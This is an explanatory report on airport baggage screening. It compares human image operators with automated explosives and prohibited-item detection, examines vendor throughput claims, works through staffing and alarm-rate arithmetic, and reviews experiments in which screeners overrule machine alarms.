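# Security screening without an image operator: the case from throughput and the cost in missed threats

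## What the machine decides and what people still do

Security screening checks people and their belongings for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items, usually before they board an aircraft or enter a guarded building. Bag screening normally starts with an X-ray image. A trained image operator looks at the image and decides whether the bag needs a search. If it does, a second member of staff, the searcher, opens the bag.

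Some newer scanners work without an image operator. Software analyses the scan and gives staff a "pass" or "search" signal, with no image to interpret. Makers advertise these scanners on throughput, the number of passengers or bags a lane can screen in an hour, but the concern is that threats will get through. An operator sometimes spots a threat that the software missed and sometimes waves through one that the software found, so it isn't obvious in advance whether removing the operator makes detection worse or better. The airport checkpoint for cabin bags is a good place to start because the division of labour there is unusually explicit.

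### One bag through the checkpoint

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires passengers to take off their coats before screening and send them through the machine as cabin baggage, unless the approved way of using the equipment allows coats to stay on. Staff may ask a passenger to take off more. Passengers usually have to take laptops out of their bags as well. With newer machines, laptops can stay in, which saves time and trays but gives the operator a more crowded image to read.

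The belt then carries the bag through the scanner. Every scanner produces an image, and one with detection software also produces a verdict. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) draws a frame around any area that might contain explosive. If an operator is on duty, they have a few seconds to choose between "OK" and "not OK". Many airports set a limit of 15 seconds, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), an experiment with professional airport screeners.

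The operator doesn't have to be near the lane, so someone may be checking the images even when passengers see nobody at a screen. *Centralised image processing* (Kuhn, 2017) describes networks that send images from many X-ray machines to a shared pool of operators, which loosens the old rule of one operator per machine.

If the image stage sends a bag for search, a searcher swabs it for traces of explosive or goes through it by hand. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) defines a hand search as a manual check of the bag and its contents, thorough enough to "reasonably ensure" that it holds nothing prohibited. A searcher who still can't tell must reject the bag or have it screened again. A bag that passes the search goes back to the passenger.

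A person makes the final decision on every bag sent to search. The other bags are cleared at the image stage, so if software alone runs that stage, no person judges them.

### What sets off an alarm

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through matter. Its intensity after a thickness *x* of material is *I* = *I*₀e^(−*μx*), where *I*₀ is the initial intensity and *μ* depends on the material. A dense object lets less through. Modern scanners measure the beam at two or more energies and compare the results to estimate the object's density and effective atomic number, a single figure that represents the mix of elements in it (see Akcay and Breckon's 2020 survey, *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*). Computed tomography (CT) scanners build up an image of the bag slice by slice, so the software can analyse a volume instead of a two-dimensional image.

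Explosives detection relies on these material properties. The scanner creates images of potential threats, as the National Academies' *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* puts it, and software compares them with set criteria. An alarm means only that something in the bag measures like an explosive, and many harmless things do. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* lists cosmetics and foodstuffs among the possible causes of false alarms, along with cases where the software merges neighbouring objects into one that meets the criteria. The machine must also alarm when an item in the bag prevents it from detecting explosives. The European Commission requires detection to be independent of the material's shape, position or orientation.

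Guns and knives pose a different problem. Many harmless objects contain the same metal as a knife, so a knife has to be recognised mostly by its shape. Developers of automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) therefore train neural networks on X-ray images in which people have labelled the weapons. One collection that Akcay and Breckon describe holds over a million images from subway stations, with guns, knives and tools marked by hand in 8,929 of them. A trained network can label a whole image, draw a box around the suspect object, or trace the object pixel by pixel.

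Detecting explosives by material and weapons by shape is a simplified description of what airport screening systems do, but it fits the systems airports buy well enough. An explosives detection system gives no alarm for a pistol, and software trained on pistols and knives gives none for a block of explosive. When Huegli and colleagues simulated an explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) in their experiment, they put no frame on any image with a gun or a knife, because the real machines wouldn't have done so. The description is simplified because some systems combine these methods. Bruno Faviero, co-founder of a company that sells such software, writes in Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence* that well-developed systems use material and density alongside shape. Researchers have also trained networks on images of explosives.

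A lane without an image operator therefore needs both kinds of software. European law already reflects this. The 2015 text let "auto clear software" analyse an image in place of a human viewer. The 2023 text requires a person to view each image from plain X-ray equipment, and allows APIDS to take over only in combination with explosives detection equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the rules but not these.

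### Hits, misses and false alarms

Comparing ways of running a lane requires a few measures. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system flags. A threat that passes as harmless is a miss, or false negative. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the system flags. Prevalence is the share of all bags that contain a threat, and positive predictive value is the share of alarms that a real threat set off.

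The table applies a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9% to ten million bags. Huegli and colleagues gave their simulated system these rates; for real machines of the type they studied, they cite hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%. The number of threats is made up, because nobody publishes the true figure. Huegli and colleagues say only that it is extremely low.

| | Threat in the bag | No threat in the bag | Total |
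|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alarms | 75 (hits) | 899,991 (false alarms) | 900,066 |
| Machine passes the bag | 25 (misses) | 9,099,909 (correct passes) | 9,099,934 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 75 in 900,066, which means about one alarm in 12,000 is a real threat. A searcher who opened fifty alarmed bags a day would encounter a real threat roughly once in 240 working days. Almost all alarms are false because almost all bags are harmless, so even a much better machine would still give mostly false alarms.

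When threats are more common, a larger share of the same machine's alarms are real. In the experiment, about 4% of the images contained a bomb, and 12 of the 46 alarms were real, or about one in four. Airports artificially raise the share of images with a target to about 2–4% through covert tests and threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored pictures of prohibited items into the images of real bags to measure how many the operator catches. But the searcher handles actual bags, so the figure of one in 12,000 still applies to the searcher's work.

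Overall accuracy, which technical papers often report, is close to useless at this prevalence. The machine in the table classifies 91% of bags correctly, but a machine that never gave an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly while missing every threat.

The hit rate counts the threats that the machine flags, but a searcher still has to find each one in the bag and may miss it.

### Five ways to divide the work

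Airports can combine operator and machine in several ways, which manufacturers and research groups call by different names. Most fit one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Images the operator sees | Can the operator clear an alarm without a search? | Can the operator flag a bag that the machine passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided viewing | All, with nothing marked | There are no alarms | The operator alone decides |
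| On-screen alarm resolution | All, with alarms marked | Yes | Yes |
| Direct search of alarms | All | No | Yes |
| Alarm-only viewing | Only those with an alarm | Yes | No |
| Operator-free screening | None | No | No |

At a traditional checkpoint, operators view the images unaided. In on-screen alarm resolution, the machine raises alarms but the operator makes every decision. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, notes that screeners work this way in some countries, so whether an operator can overrule the machine depends partly on the airport's location.

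Huegli and colleagues use the term "automated decision" for sending every bag that triggers an alarm straight to search. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) use the same term in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, and think airports should consider the approach. Huegli and colleagues say explicitly that someone should still look carefully at every image, so their support for "automated decision" is not support for screening without an operator, even though the term may suggest it.

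Alarm-only viewing is already used for hold baggage, and manufacturers are now bringing it to the cabin checkpoint. *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), from the Canadian screening authority CATSA, reports preliminary tests of an "image-on-alarm-only" mode on CT scanners at its test facility. In Europe, one product has been certified for this use, according to *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector* (Passenger Terminal Today, April 2026).

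Real lanes can also mix these arrangements. Faviero describes a halfway stage in which software clears only low-density bags with nothing suspicious in them, and the operator views the rest. The final stage Faviero lists combines alarm-only viewing with operator-free screening. The operator sees only the bags the software is unsure about, less than 5% in the company's own experience, and the software sends the others directly to search or release.

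Whether a screener may clear an alarm by looking at the image can depend on the type of alarm, even within one lane. For explosives alarms, the European Commission's 2023 text requires further screening by an additional method, so nobody may clear them from the image alone. Systems that airports installed before July 2023 and run without APIDS are an exception. For APIDS alarms, the text requires only that the screener be satisfied that nothing prohibited gets through, which would allow the screener to decide from the image.

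### Overruling an alarm and taking a second look

The last two columns of the table matter most for detection. "Removing the operator" can mean that nobody may overrule an alarm, or that nobody rechecks the bags the machine has passed. These changes have opposite effects on detection, though people often discuss them as one.

An operator who can overrule the machine's alarms will clear mostly false ones, which spares passengers a search and keeps the queue moving, but will occasionally clear a real one. Without that power, all 75 alarmed threats in the example reach the searcher, along with all 899,991 false alarms. Removing the power can therefore only improve detection, but it means more searches.

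The second look concerns the 25 threats that set off no alarm. An operator who views every image may still find some of them, but without an operator all 25 go through. Dropping this look saves operators' time, but it can't improve detection and may reduce it.

Invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose the machine alarms on 75 of 100 threats, and the operator wrongly clears 15 of those but spots 10 of the other 25. On-screen alarm resolution then flags 70 threats, operator-free screening flags 75, direct search of alarms flags 85, and alarm-only viewing flags 60. If the operator spots 20 of the 25 instead, on-screen alarm resolution flags 80, more than operator-free screening. Whether the operator is worth having depends on how many threats they wrongly clear compared with how many they spot that the machine missed, and both have to be measured.

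It also depends on the threat. If the lane has explosives detection but no APIDS, the machine's hit rate for guns and knives is zero, and only the second look catches them.

Psychologists have a term for how operators respond to each power. Compliance is how far they go along with an alarm, and reliance is how far they go along with the absence of one. After many false alarms, operators may start to ignore true ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Automation bias is the habit of accepting the machine's verdict instead of checking for oneself, and it can make the second look a formality. Both failures are easy to understand in the example, where one alarm in 12,000 is real and only about one passed bag in 364,000 contains a threat. An operator who trusts the machine's "pass" is therefore right nearly every time. Huegli and colleagues call such heavy reliance seemingly rational, even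 though it led their screeners to miss bombs.

They advised searching every alarmed bag and still viewing every image. Under alarm-only viewing, the operator can clear an alarmed bag without a search and doesn't see the images the machine has cleared. This requires the fewest searches of the four arrangements that use a machine, which explains much of its appeal to a busy airport, but with a given machine it can't flag more threats than any of the other three. CATSA expects officers to do better when they can concentrate on higher-risk images, and perhaps they will clear fewer real threats that way. Even if they never cleared one, alarm-only viewing would flag only as many threats as operator-free screening.

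## How much faster a lane runs without an image operator

An airport that stops having operators check images of the bags its scanner has cleared expects a faster queue. The best-known promise of such a gain concerns COBRA, a CT scanner for cabin bags from the American company Analogic.

### The COBRA claim

In July 2016 Analogic's chief executive, James Green, told a Boston television station that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most US checkpoints, could screen roughly 150 passengers an hour. He said COBRA could raise that to more than 300. Security Sales & Integration's *Airport Security Machine Examines Carry-on Bags Without Human Screeners* (2016) reported the interview. The trade press soon attributed the increase to the absence of an operator, most plainly in SEN News' *COBRA Doubles Security Bag Screening Throughput With No Human Operator*.

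The offer came after passengers at several major US airports had waited up to 50 minutes in May 2016. In a master's thesis on checkpoint queues, *Simulation Modeling Approach for Evaluating a Solution Designed to Alleviate the Congestion*, Janer Rubio (2017) points to a screening staff 12% smaller than in 2013 and summer traffic 15% higher.

There is a decent argument that removing the operator makes the lane faster. An operator reads one image at a time, and a bag can't go on to the passenger or the searcher until the operator has decided. When a crowded bag takes longer, the belt stops and everyone behind it waits. Operators also tire and change shifts, while software takes about the same time for every bag and needs no relief. If reading images is the slowest step, removing it lets the lane run as fast as the belt. According to Janer Rubio, several earlier studies identified the X-ray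 stage as the main obstacle to passenger flow.

### People read the images in COBRA lanes

Eight months before Green's interview, Analogic's vice president of engineering presented the same machine at Northeastern University. Urchuk (2015), in *Analogic Checkpoint CT*, called COBRA "field proven" to 400 passengers an hour and gave an average image review time of under seven seconds. So people were reviewing images when Analogic collected its data, though Urchuk doesn't say whether they saw every image or only those with an alarm. The rate is also higher than the one Green later promised without image operators.

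The TSA had tried COBRA long before that, installing it at airports in Cleveland in August 2007, Baltimore in October and Dallas/Fort Worth in December. In Baltimore, operators rotated and sliced a three-dimensional image on a screen to decide whether to open a bag, according to AviationPros' *New airport scanner gives TSA clearer view of bags* (2007). Each shift needed four trained staff. Analogic put the machine's speed at about 400 bags an hour. A TSA official said passengers took three minutes from joining the line to collecting their things, and a few minutes longer at the older machines.

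Airport Improvement reported an estimate by Ed Kilborn, an Analogic manager, that the machine in Dallas handled the bags of 3,000 to 4,000 travellers on a heavy day. The lane usually ran for 12 to 15 hours, so it averaged 200 to 333 travellers an hour across busy and quiet periods. Officers viewed the images there too. A TSA spokesperson said COBRA lines often moved faster than ordinary ones, but the agency had no plans at the time to install more.

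Analogic later spent two years testing its checkpoint CT system at Amsterdam Schiphol and London Luton, finishing in February 2016. Passenger Terminal Today (2016) reported the company's account of the results, which was over a million bags, very few false alarms and "increased throughput", but gave no rate. A million bags in two years is about 1,400 a day across the two airports. One lane running at 400 bags an hour would screen that many in three and a half hours, so the total is little evidence of how the lanes performed at peak times. When Schiphol went on to test two more scanners, it told passengers that staff still rotated each bag's image on the screen and inspected it.

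| COBRA figure | Who gave it | Did people view images? |
|---|---|---|
| From about 150 to more than 300 passengers an hour | Analogic's chief executive, in Security Sales & Integration (vendor's claim) | Not according to the claim |
| Up to 400 passengers an hour | Urchuk (vendor's claim) | Yes, for under 7 seconds on average |
| About 400 bags an hour | Analogic, in AviationPros (vendor's claim) | Yes |
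| 200–333 travellers an hour | Worked out from Analogic's estimate in Airport Improvement (vendor's claim) | Yes |

Every figure in the table comes from the manufacturer. None compares the same lane with and without an operator, which would show how much faster the lane runs without one.

### Packed bags, belts and trays

Green also said that passengers could leave liquids, gels and laptops in their bags. Kilborn gave this as the reason for COBRA's speed in Dallas. Leaving these items in bags doesn't depend on who reads the image, and it can account for a doubling of speed on its own.

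*Checkpoint Security Screening Trade-offs (2015)*, a set of slides from a workshop in Boston, lists how many passengers an hour a US lane handled under successive rules. Before September 2001 the rate was 180–220. After the attempted shoe bombing that year, passengers had to take off their shoes, and the rate fell to 140–150. The restrictions on liquids in 2006 cut it to 110–130, and the body searches that followed an attempted bombing in 2009 cut it to 90–110. In PreCheck lanes, where travellers vetted by the TSA keep their shoes on and their bags packed, the rate was 250–280.

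All these lanes had an operator reading the images, yet the PreCheck lanes were roughly two and a half times as fast as the ordinary ones. Leaving bags packed doesn't explain the whole gain, since PreCheck passengers also mostly walk through a metal detector instead of a body scanner, and many of them fly often and know the routine. Still, the gain is larger than the one Green promised.

European companies make similar claims about CT. Lufthansa Group's policy brief *Fast and broad deployment of technology* (2023) claims that staff with the new scanners can screen more than twice as many travellers in the same time, because nobody has to unpack. Lufthansa wanted airports to buy the scanners quickly, so it had an interest in a high figure. But the brief treats automatic detection as a later step, for which the EU still had to create a legal basis, so the doubling doesn't depend on software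 replacing the operator. Smiths Detection, a rival of Analogic, promised screening in a third of the time at Munich. AviationPros' *3D Cabin Bag Scanners To Transform Security Screening at Munich Airport* (2023) traces that estimate partly to a trial at Paris Orly.

Lane speed also depends on what passengers bring. International Airport Review reported that Schiphol opened lanes for people with one small bag and no trolley case, and that these lanes handled 15–20% more passengers than regular lanes.

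A faster belt also increases throughput. On older machines the belt tends to stop and start. Urchuk's slides advertise continuous flow instead, and give a rate of up to 600 passengers an hour for ConneCT, COBRA's successor. Passenger Terminal Today's 2016 report gives a rate of up to 900 items an hour for the new system. Both figures are vendor claims for a machine that Analogic had not yet launched.

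The Baltimore machine also had a second belt underneath that carried empty trays back to the start, so staff didn't have to. Bags backing up at the far end of the lane can be a bigger problem. A 2005 study at Dallas/Fort Worth, which Janer Rubio describes, attributed much of the delay at the X-ray to what passengers did before and after it. They began unpacking only when they reached the tables, and afterwards they repacked beside the exit rollers instead of moving to the benches. Once the rollers were full, the next bag couldn't leave the scanner. An earlier simulation by Janer and Rossetti replaced the rollers with a continuously circulating conveyor and found that throughput could rise by more than 28% within the TSA's waiting-time limit.

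An airport that buys a modern lane usually gets several of these improvements at once. If it also removes the operator on the same day, a before-and-after comparison will measure only the combined gain, and readers will credit all of it to whichever change the airport publicizes.

### The slowest stage sets the pace

A lane is a chain of stages, from unpacking to repacking, and over any length of time it can't run faster than the slowest of them. Leaving out the passengers, its capacity in bags per hour is

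capacity = min(*B*, 3,600*v*/*t*, 60*s*/(*am*))

where *B* is the number of bags the belt can carry in an hour, *v* is the number of operators, *t* is the seconds each image takes, *s* is the number of searchers, *a* is the share of bags they have to search and *m* is the minutes each search takes.

Suppose the belt can carry 600 bags an hour and one operator takes seven seconds per image, roughly the time Urchuk reported. The operator can read about 514 images an hour (3,600/7), which limits the lane to that rate. Without the operator, the lane can run at 600 bags an hour, 17% faster.

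The answer is very sensitive to the viewing time:

| Average time per image | Images one operator reads in an hour | Gain from removing the operator (belt at 600 bags an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | None, because the belt is slower |
| 7 seconds | 514 | 17% |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 67% |
| 12 seconds | 300 | 100% |
| 15 seconds | 240 | 150% |

So a doubling isn't absurd. If each passenger puts two items on the belt, Green's 150 passengers an hour means 300 images, or 12 seconds each. A lane that really was waiting for its operator all that time would double its rate if software took over. (Fifteen seconds is the limit at many airports, not a typical viewing time.)

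But Analogic's own average was under seven seconds per item. At seven seconds per item and two items per passenger, a COBRA lane with an operator could handle about 257 passengers an hour. Of the 150 extra passengers that Green promised, 107 would get through with an operator, and the other 43 would depend on removing the operator. Two items per passenger is an assumption, and a different number would change this split.

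This leaves out the time it takes to search flagged bags. At the 9% false alarm rate from the earlier example, 600 bags an hour produce 54 searches. If each takes three minutes, that is 162 minutes of work every hour, which requires 2.7 searchers. With two searchers the lane drops to 444 bags an hour, and with one to 222.

Removing an operator who can overrule alarms can slow the lane. Suppose the operator clears two alarms out of three, so that 3% of bags go to search. At 514 bags an hour, that means about 15 searches an hour, which one searcher can manage. If the airport moved this operator to the search bench, the lane would have two searchers but would slow from 514 bags an hour to 444.

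False alarm rates vary between certified machines, and at 600 bags an hour each additional percentage point takes up another 0.3 of a searcher's time. In a lane without an operator, the software that detects guns and knives adds its own false alarms.

### What the simulations tested

Real lanes run below the capacity in the formula because a delay at one stage can hold up the others. Several alarms in a row can fill the search bench, and then bags back up into the scanner and the belt stops, even if the searchers keep up on average. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) gives the example of a lane with only one trace detector, the device that analyses a searcher's swab. This may not slow the lane until it keeps searchers from opening bags and a backlog forms. Spreadsheets handle these knock-on effects badly, so researchers use discrete event simulation, in which a computer steps through the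 lane's events one after another, with random variation in how long each takes.

Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016), in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*, applied this method to explosives detection for cabin bags. They tried 15 false alarm rates and a baseline with no detection system, three groups of operators with different experience, and three lengths of time for resolving an alarm with trace detection. They took their settings from an experiment on how people work with the machine and from an analysis of the job. They simulated 192 conditions for 200 hours each, or 38,400 hours of screening, which would take about six years in a live trial running 18 hours a day.

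According to CASRA, the results made it possible to recommend ways of introducing explosives detection "without a negative impact on throughput". CASRA's summary gives no passenger rate for any of the 15 false alarm levels, so it doesn't show how much each extra alarm slows the lane. Even so, it matters that Sterchi and Schwaninger were looking for ways to stop the machine from slowing the lane down. Their simulation also kept operators at the screen, so it didn't test a lane without them.

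Wyssenbach, Sterchi and Schwaninger later modelled a Swiss checkpoint using video recordings and staff interviews. They used the model to study random checks and checks based on passenger risk, again with operators in place.

Janer Rubio also reviews other researchers' measurements and simulations of single stages. Wetter, Lipphardt and Hofer observed two checkpoints at a large European airport for a year from October 2008. Throughput depended heavily on the number of bags that staff searched by hand. When the airport reassigned the officer who helped passengers unpack to be a second bag searcher, throughput rose by about 18%, but staff were under more strain. The worked example gains about as much from removing the operator, whereas the 18% comes from a working airport. It is a rough figure because the observers couldn't control everything else that changed over the year.

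Dorton and Liu (2016) found in a simulation that the alarm rate strongly affected throughput, while the number of items per passenger had no effect. Janer Rubio attributes the second, odd-looking finding to how the simulation worked. It gave each passenger, not each bag, a chance of setting off an alarm, so extra bags couldn't cause extra searches. The finding about alarms isn't affected in the same way, and it agrees with what Wetter and colleagues saw.

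Airports can also speed up image reading without eliminating it. Leone and Liu (2011) calculated that limiting viewing time, and sending any item that exceeded the limit to search, could cut waiting by 43%. This removes the long pauses, and an operator still looks at every bag. Paul and colleagues (2009) found that X-ray processing times at an airport were shorter in busy hours than in quiet ones. If operators were working faster under pressure, a whole-day average overstates how much they slow the lane at its busiest, when speed matters most.

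### Alarm-only viewing reaches the airports

Since 2025 a few companies have obtained approval for software that makes alarm-only viewing possible at the cabin checkpoint, so there should now be lanes to measure. SeeTrue (2026), which sells such software, announced in January that airports working this way had seen "immediate gains in throughput", but it didn't name the airports or give any figures.

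In June the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security used SeeTrue's alarm-only system at Nashville's airport, after an earlier demonstration in Las Vegas. SeeTrue (2026) called this a field operational assessment but gave no results. A month later SeeTrue (2026) reported TSA certification and installations in PreCheck lanes at several airports for the football World Cup. It promised faster throughput without more staff but again gave no figure.

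The other suppliers' announcements are no more precise. Smiths Detection (2026) claims that its software reduces image review "significantly". Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX* reports that Italy approved that software in July for all its airports, with higher throughput among the intended benefits. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes how the company put prohibited-items software on more than 50 CT scanners in Frankfurt after several months of testing. Staff make the final decisions with the software's help. Fraport says they can check more efficiently, but it hasn't given a rate.

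None of these companies has published passengers per hour for the same lane before and after the change, so the vendors' claimed gains from alarm-only viewing remain unverified. The omission is strange, because networked scanners already count bags, and running a lane for a few weeks in each mode with the same staffing would measure the difference. Perhaps the customers regard the figures as confidential.

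A faster lane doesn't guarantee a faster checkpoint, either, because an airport with little space may have to give up a lane to fit new equipment. International Airport Review therefore advises judging the investment by the throughput of the whole checkpoint. For example, four lanes at 600 bags an hour screen 2,400 bags an hour in total, fewer than the 2,570 that five lanes screen at 514 each.

### Fewer staff, or the same staff in another room

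Even if the queue moved no faster, an airport might want to remove operators to save money. Urchuk cited an estimate from the airports' trade association that security accounts for 35% of airport operating costs. Lufthansa Group argued that automatic detection would let fewer employees check more people, which would help with staff shortages. At a trade fair, SeeTrue told Passenger Terminal Today that airports could have "higher throughput with less headcount". These claims all come from companies with something to gain, but the basic point is sound because a lane with an operator needs someone paid to look at every bag.

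Operators don't have to sit beside the belt, however. Schiphol adopted remote viewing years before it had software that could replace an operator. Louwerse (2014), in *Schiphol Security Service*, explained the advantages. An operator in a shared pool gets the next image from any lane, instead of sitting idle when one lane has no bags. Remote operators don't handle trays, and their shift changes don't interrupt the belt. When the airport gets busy, it can add an operator to the pool instead of opening another lane.

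This removes much of the speed argument. At seven seconds per image, a belt carrying 600 bags an hour needs 1.17 operators. A single lane can't add a fraction of an operator, but six lanes can share seven operators and all run at 600. They gain the full 17% with one extra operator between them, and a person still looks at every bag. A real pool would need some spare capacity for sudden rushes. Remote viewing was still part of the checkpoint four years later, when Schiphol (2018) listed lower false alarm rates, shorter decision times and further automation as separate goals for its CT trials.

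With a pool, we can compare the staff each arrangement needs. The table uses the same lane as before, with 600 bags an hour, alarms on 9% of them, seven seconds per image and three minutes per search. We assume that an operator who is allowed to clear alarms clears two out of three, and we leave out bags without alarms that the operator sends to search.

| Arrangement | Operators per lane | Searchers per lane | Total |
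|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search of alarms | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Operator-free screening | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| On-screen alarm resolution | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Alarm-only viewing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Operator-free screening needs more people than on-screen alarm resolution here, because looking at an image takes seven seconds and a search takes 180. Viewing every bag saves staff time overall if it prevents a search on at least one bag in 26, or about 4%. With a machine that alarmed on only 3% of bags, an operator could not prevent that many searches, so operator-free screening would need fewer people.

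Alarm-only viewing takes by far the least operator time. Each lane sends the operator 54 images an hour, which take a little over six minutes to view, so one person could cover about nine lanes. If alarmed images took 15 seconds each, one person could still cover four. The saving depends on sharing an operator among lanes, since an operator who served only one would be idle for most of the hour.

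Both arrangements that let an operator clear alarms have low totals because the operator can clear them, which European rules don't allow for explosives alarms on newer equipment. On those alarms the operator saves the airport no work, and the only benefit of the seven seconds spent on every other bag is the chance of spotting something the machine missed.

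## Experiments with airport screeners

At a real checkpoint, nobody knows how many threats got through, so researchers can't count how many true alarms operators wrongly clear or how many threats they catch that the machine missed. In a simulator, researchers know what every bag contains and can count both. Psychologists at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW) and at CASRA have run a series of these experiments with professional screeners. The screeners look at X-ray images, some with red frames where a simulated explosives detection system has raised an alarm, and click "OK" or "not OK" for each bag.

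### Why operators miss threats

The group measures compliance as the share of alarmed images on which a screener clicks "not OK", and reliance as the share of images without an alarm on which they click "OK". Both measures are more informative when restricted to images that contain a bomb. On those images, low compliance means that the screener is overruling correct alarms, and high reliance means that they are missing bombs that the machine also missed.

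In the cry-wolf effect, operators start to ignore true alarms after many false ones. In extreme cases, they stop responding to alarms altogether, according to earlier research that Huegli and colleagues reviewed in 2022.

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked, makes operators rely more on the machine. In bag screening, the dangerous result is an omission error, when no alarm appears and the operator passes a bag they should have stopped. (Operators can also go along with a false alarm, but that only leads to an unnecessary search.) Omission errors occur mainly with machines that have a high hit rate, because operators have little reason to expect a miss. A better machine should therefore weaken the cry-wolf effect but may make omission errors more common.

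Both problems get worse when the images are hard to read. An operator who can't tell whether a frame surrounds a bomb must rely mostly on the machine's track record.

People miss a target more often when it rarely appears. This low-prevalence effect occurs even without a machine. Part of the reason seems to be that, after hundreds of harmless bags, people want stronger evidence before they click "not OK". They then flag fewer harmless bags, but also fewer threats.

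Researchers try to separate this reluctance from skill. The usual measure of skill is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. According to Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, studies that varied the prevalence of targets favour a different measure:

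*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × (*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)), with *s* = 0.6

If a screener becomes more reluctant to flag bags but no less skilled, *d*ₐ should stay the same, so we can use it to estimate how far the hit rate falls. Suppose a screener flags 90% of bombs and 5% of harmless bags. If bombs become rarer and the screener now flags only 1% of harmless bags, the formula gives a hit rate of about 81%. For a harder type of bomb that the screener used to flag 70% of the time, the hit rate drops to about 55%. These starting rates are invented, but they show that the loss can be large, especially for difficult targets.

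A machine with a fixed threshold avoids this problem because it flags the same share of bombs whether they turn up every day or once in ten years.

### Overruling true alarms

Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared three of the arrangements in 2018, in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. Some screeners viewed images unaided, some could overrule the machine's alarms, and in a third condition every alarmed bag went to search. The targets were complete bombs and bare explosives. Screeners learn to recognise the parts of a complete bomb, which are a power source, a trigger, a detonator and usually wires, but a bare explosive has none of these.

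Experienced screeners were good at finding complete bombs without help, so the machine improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job were much better at detecting both when they used the machine. The two airports also differed in how familiar their screeners were with automated aids, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

Direct search of alarms gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms, which the researchers thought airports could cope with. The better detection was partly inevitable, since screeners who can't overrule alarms can't overrule true ones. But the experiment also showed that screeners with the power to overrule alarms used it badly. According to CASRA's later summary of the findings, they tended to ignore many alarms. They also sometimes couldn't tell a bare explosive from something harmless.

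National aviation authorities wanted to know whether newer machines had the same problem, since the 2018 experiments had simulated an older type that shows the bag from only one angle. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with images from two angles. (Hügli and Huegli are the same person.) The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, and could overrule every alarm. They worked with one of three simulated machines, which CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes in detail:

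| Simulated machine | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The first two machines are equally good at telling explosives from harmless material, with a *d*′ of about 1.9 each. They differ only in how much evidence triggers an alarm. The third has a *d*′ of about 0.8 because it ignores most bags.

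The last two columns are very close. Screeners followed about as many alarms as were real, which psychologists call probability matching. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019), in *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, had already suggested that screeners do this, particularly with difficult targets. It is a poor strategy for finding bombs. If missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, screeners should search every bag whose alarm has a 30% chance of being real.

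With the typical machine, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. If they had not been allowed to overrule the machine, it would have caught 86% of the explosives. But screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, and they cleared so many false alarms that the typical machine led to about as many needless searches as machines with a quarter of its false alarm rate. Allowing screeners to resolve alarms on screen therefore reduces needless searches but lets more explosives through.

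Hügli and colleagues advise giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are justified, which is practically always the case at an airport. According to CASRA, only about 1–2% of the images a screener sees contain real or simulated explosives, even with test images and covert tests included. If the typical machine marked test images as reliably as real explosives, only 4–8% of its alarms would be justified. For a CT machine with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the share would be 14–25%. For half of its alarms to be justified, a machine would need a false alarm rate below 2%.

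In 2022 Huegli and colleagues made the task harder by putting every bomb, gun and knife inside an electronic device. They tested 100 screeners but analysed only 98, because two had received the same identification number by mistake. About half had less than a year's experience. One group saw the devices in separate trays without a machine's alarms, a second saw them in the same kind of trays with alarms, and a third saw them inside packed bags with alarms. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The machine flagged 12 of those bombs and raised 34 false alarms. The screeners knew its hit rate and false alarm rate in advance and had practised with feedback.

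Screeners overruled 42% of the true alarms when the electronics were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. The average screener in the tray group ordered a search for 7 of the 12 true alarms and 4 of the 34 false ones. This spared 30 harmless items a search but let through five bombs that the machine had detected. The tray group followed about 25% of all alarms, and 26% were real, so its behaviour also looks like probability matching. The bag group followed only about 18%.

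Screeners aided by the machine found more bombs in trays than the unaided group, but their detection rate was about 25 percentage points below the machine's own 75%. For aided screeners who saw packed bags, the rate was about 35 points below it. The experiment had no unaided group for packed bags, so we can't tell how much the machine helped there.

Screeners also filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the machine. Their answers did not correlate significantly with how often they followed its alarms or accepted the absence of an alarm. Asking operators whether they trust a machine is therefore a poor way to predict how they will use it.

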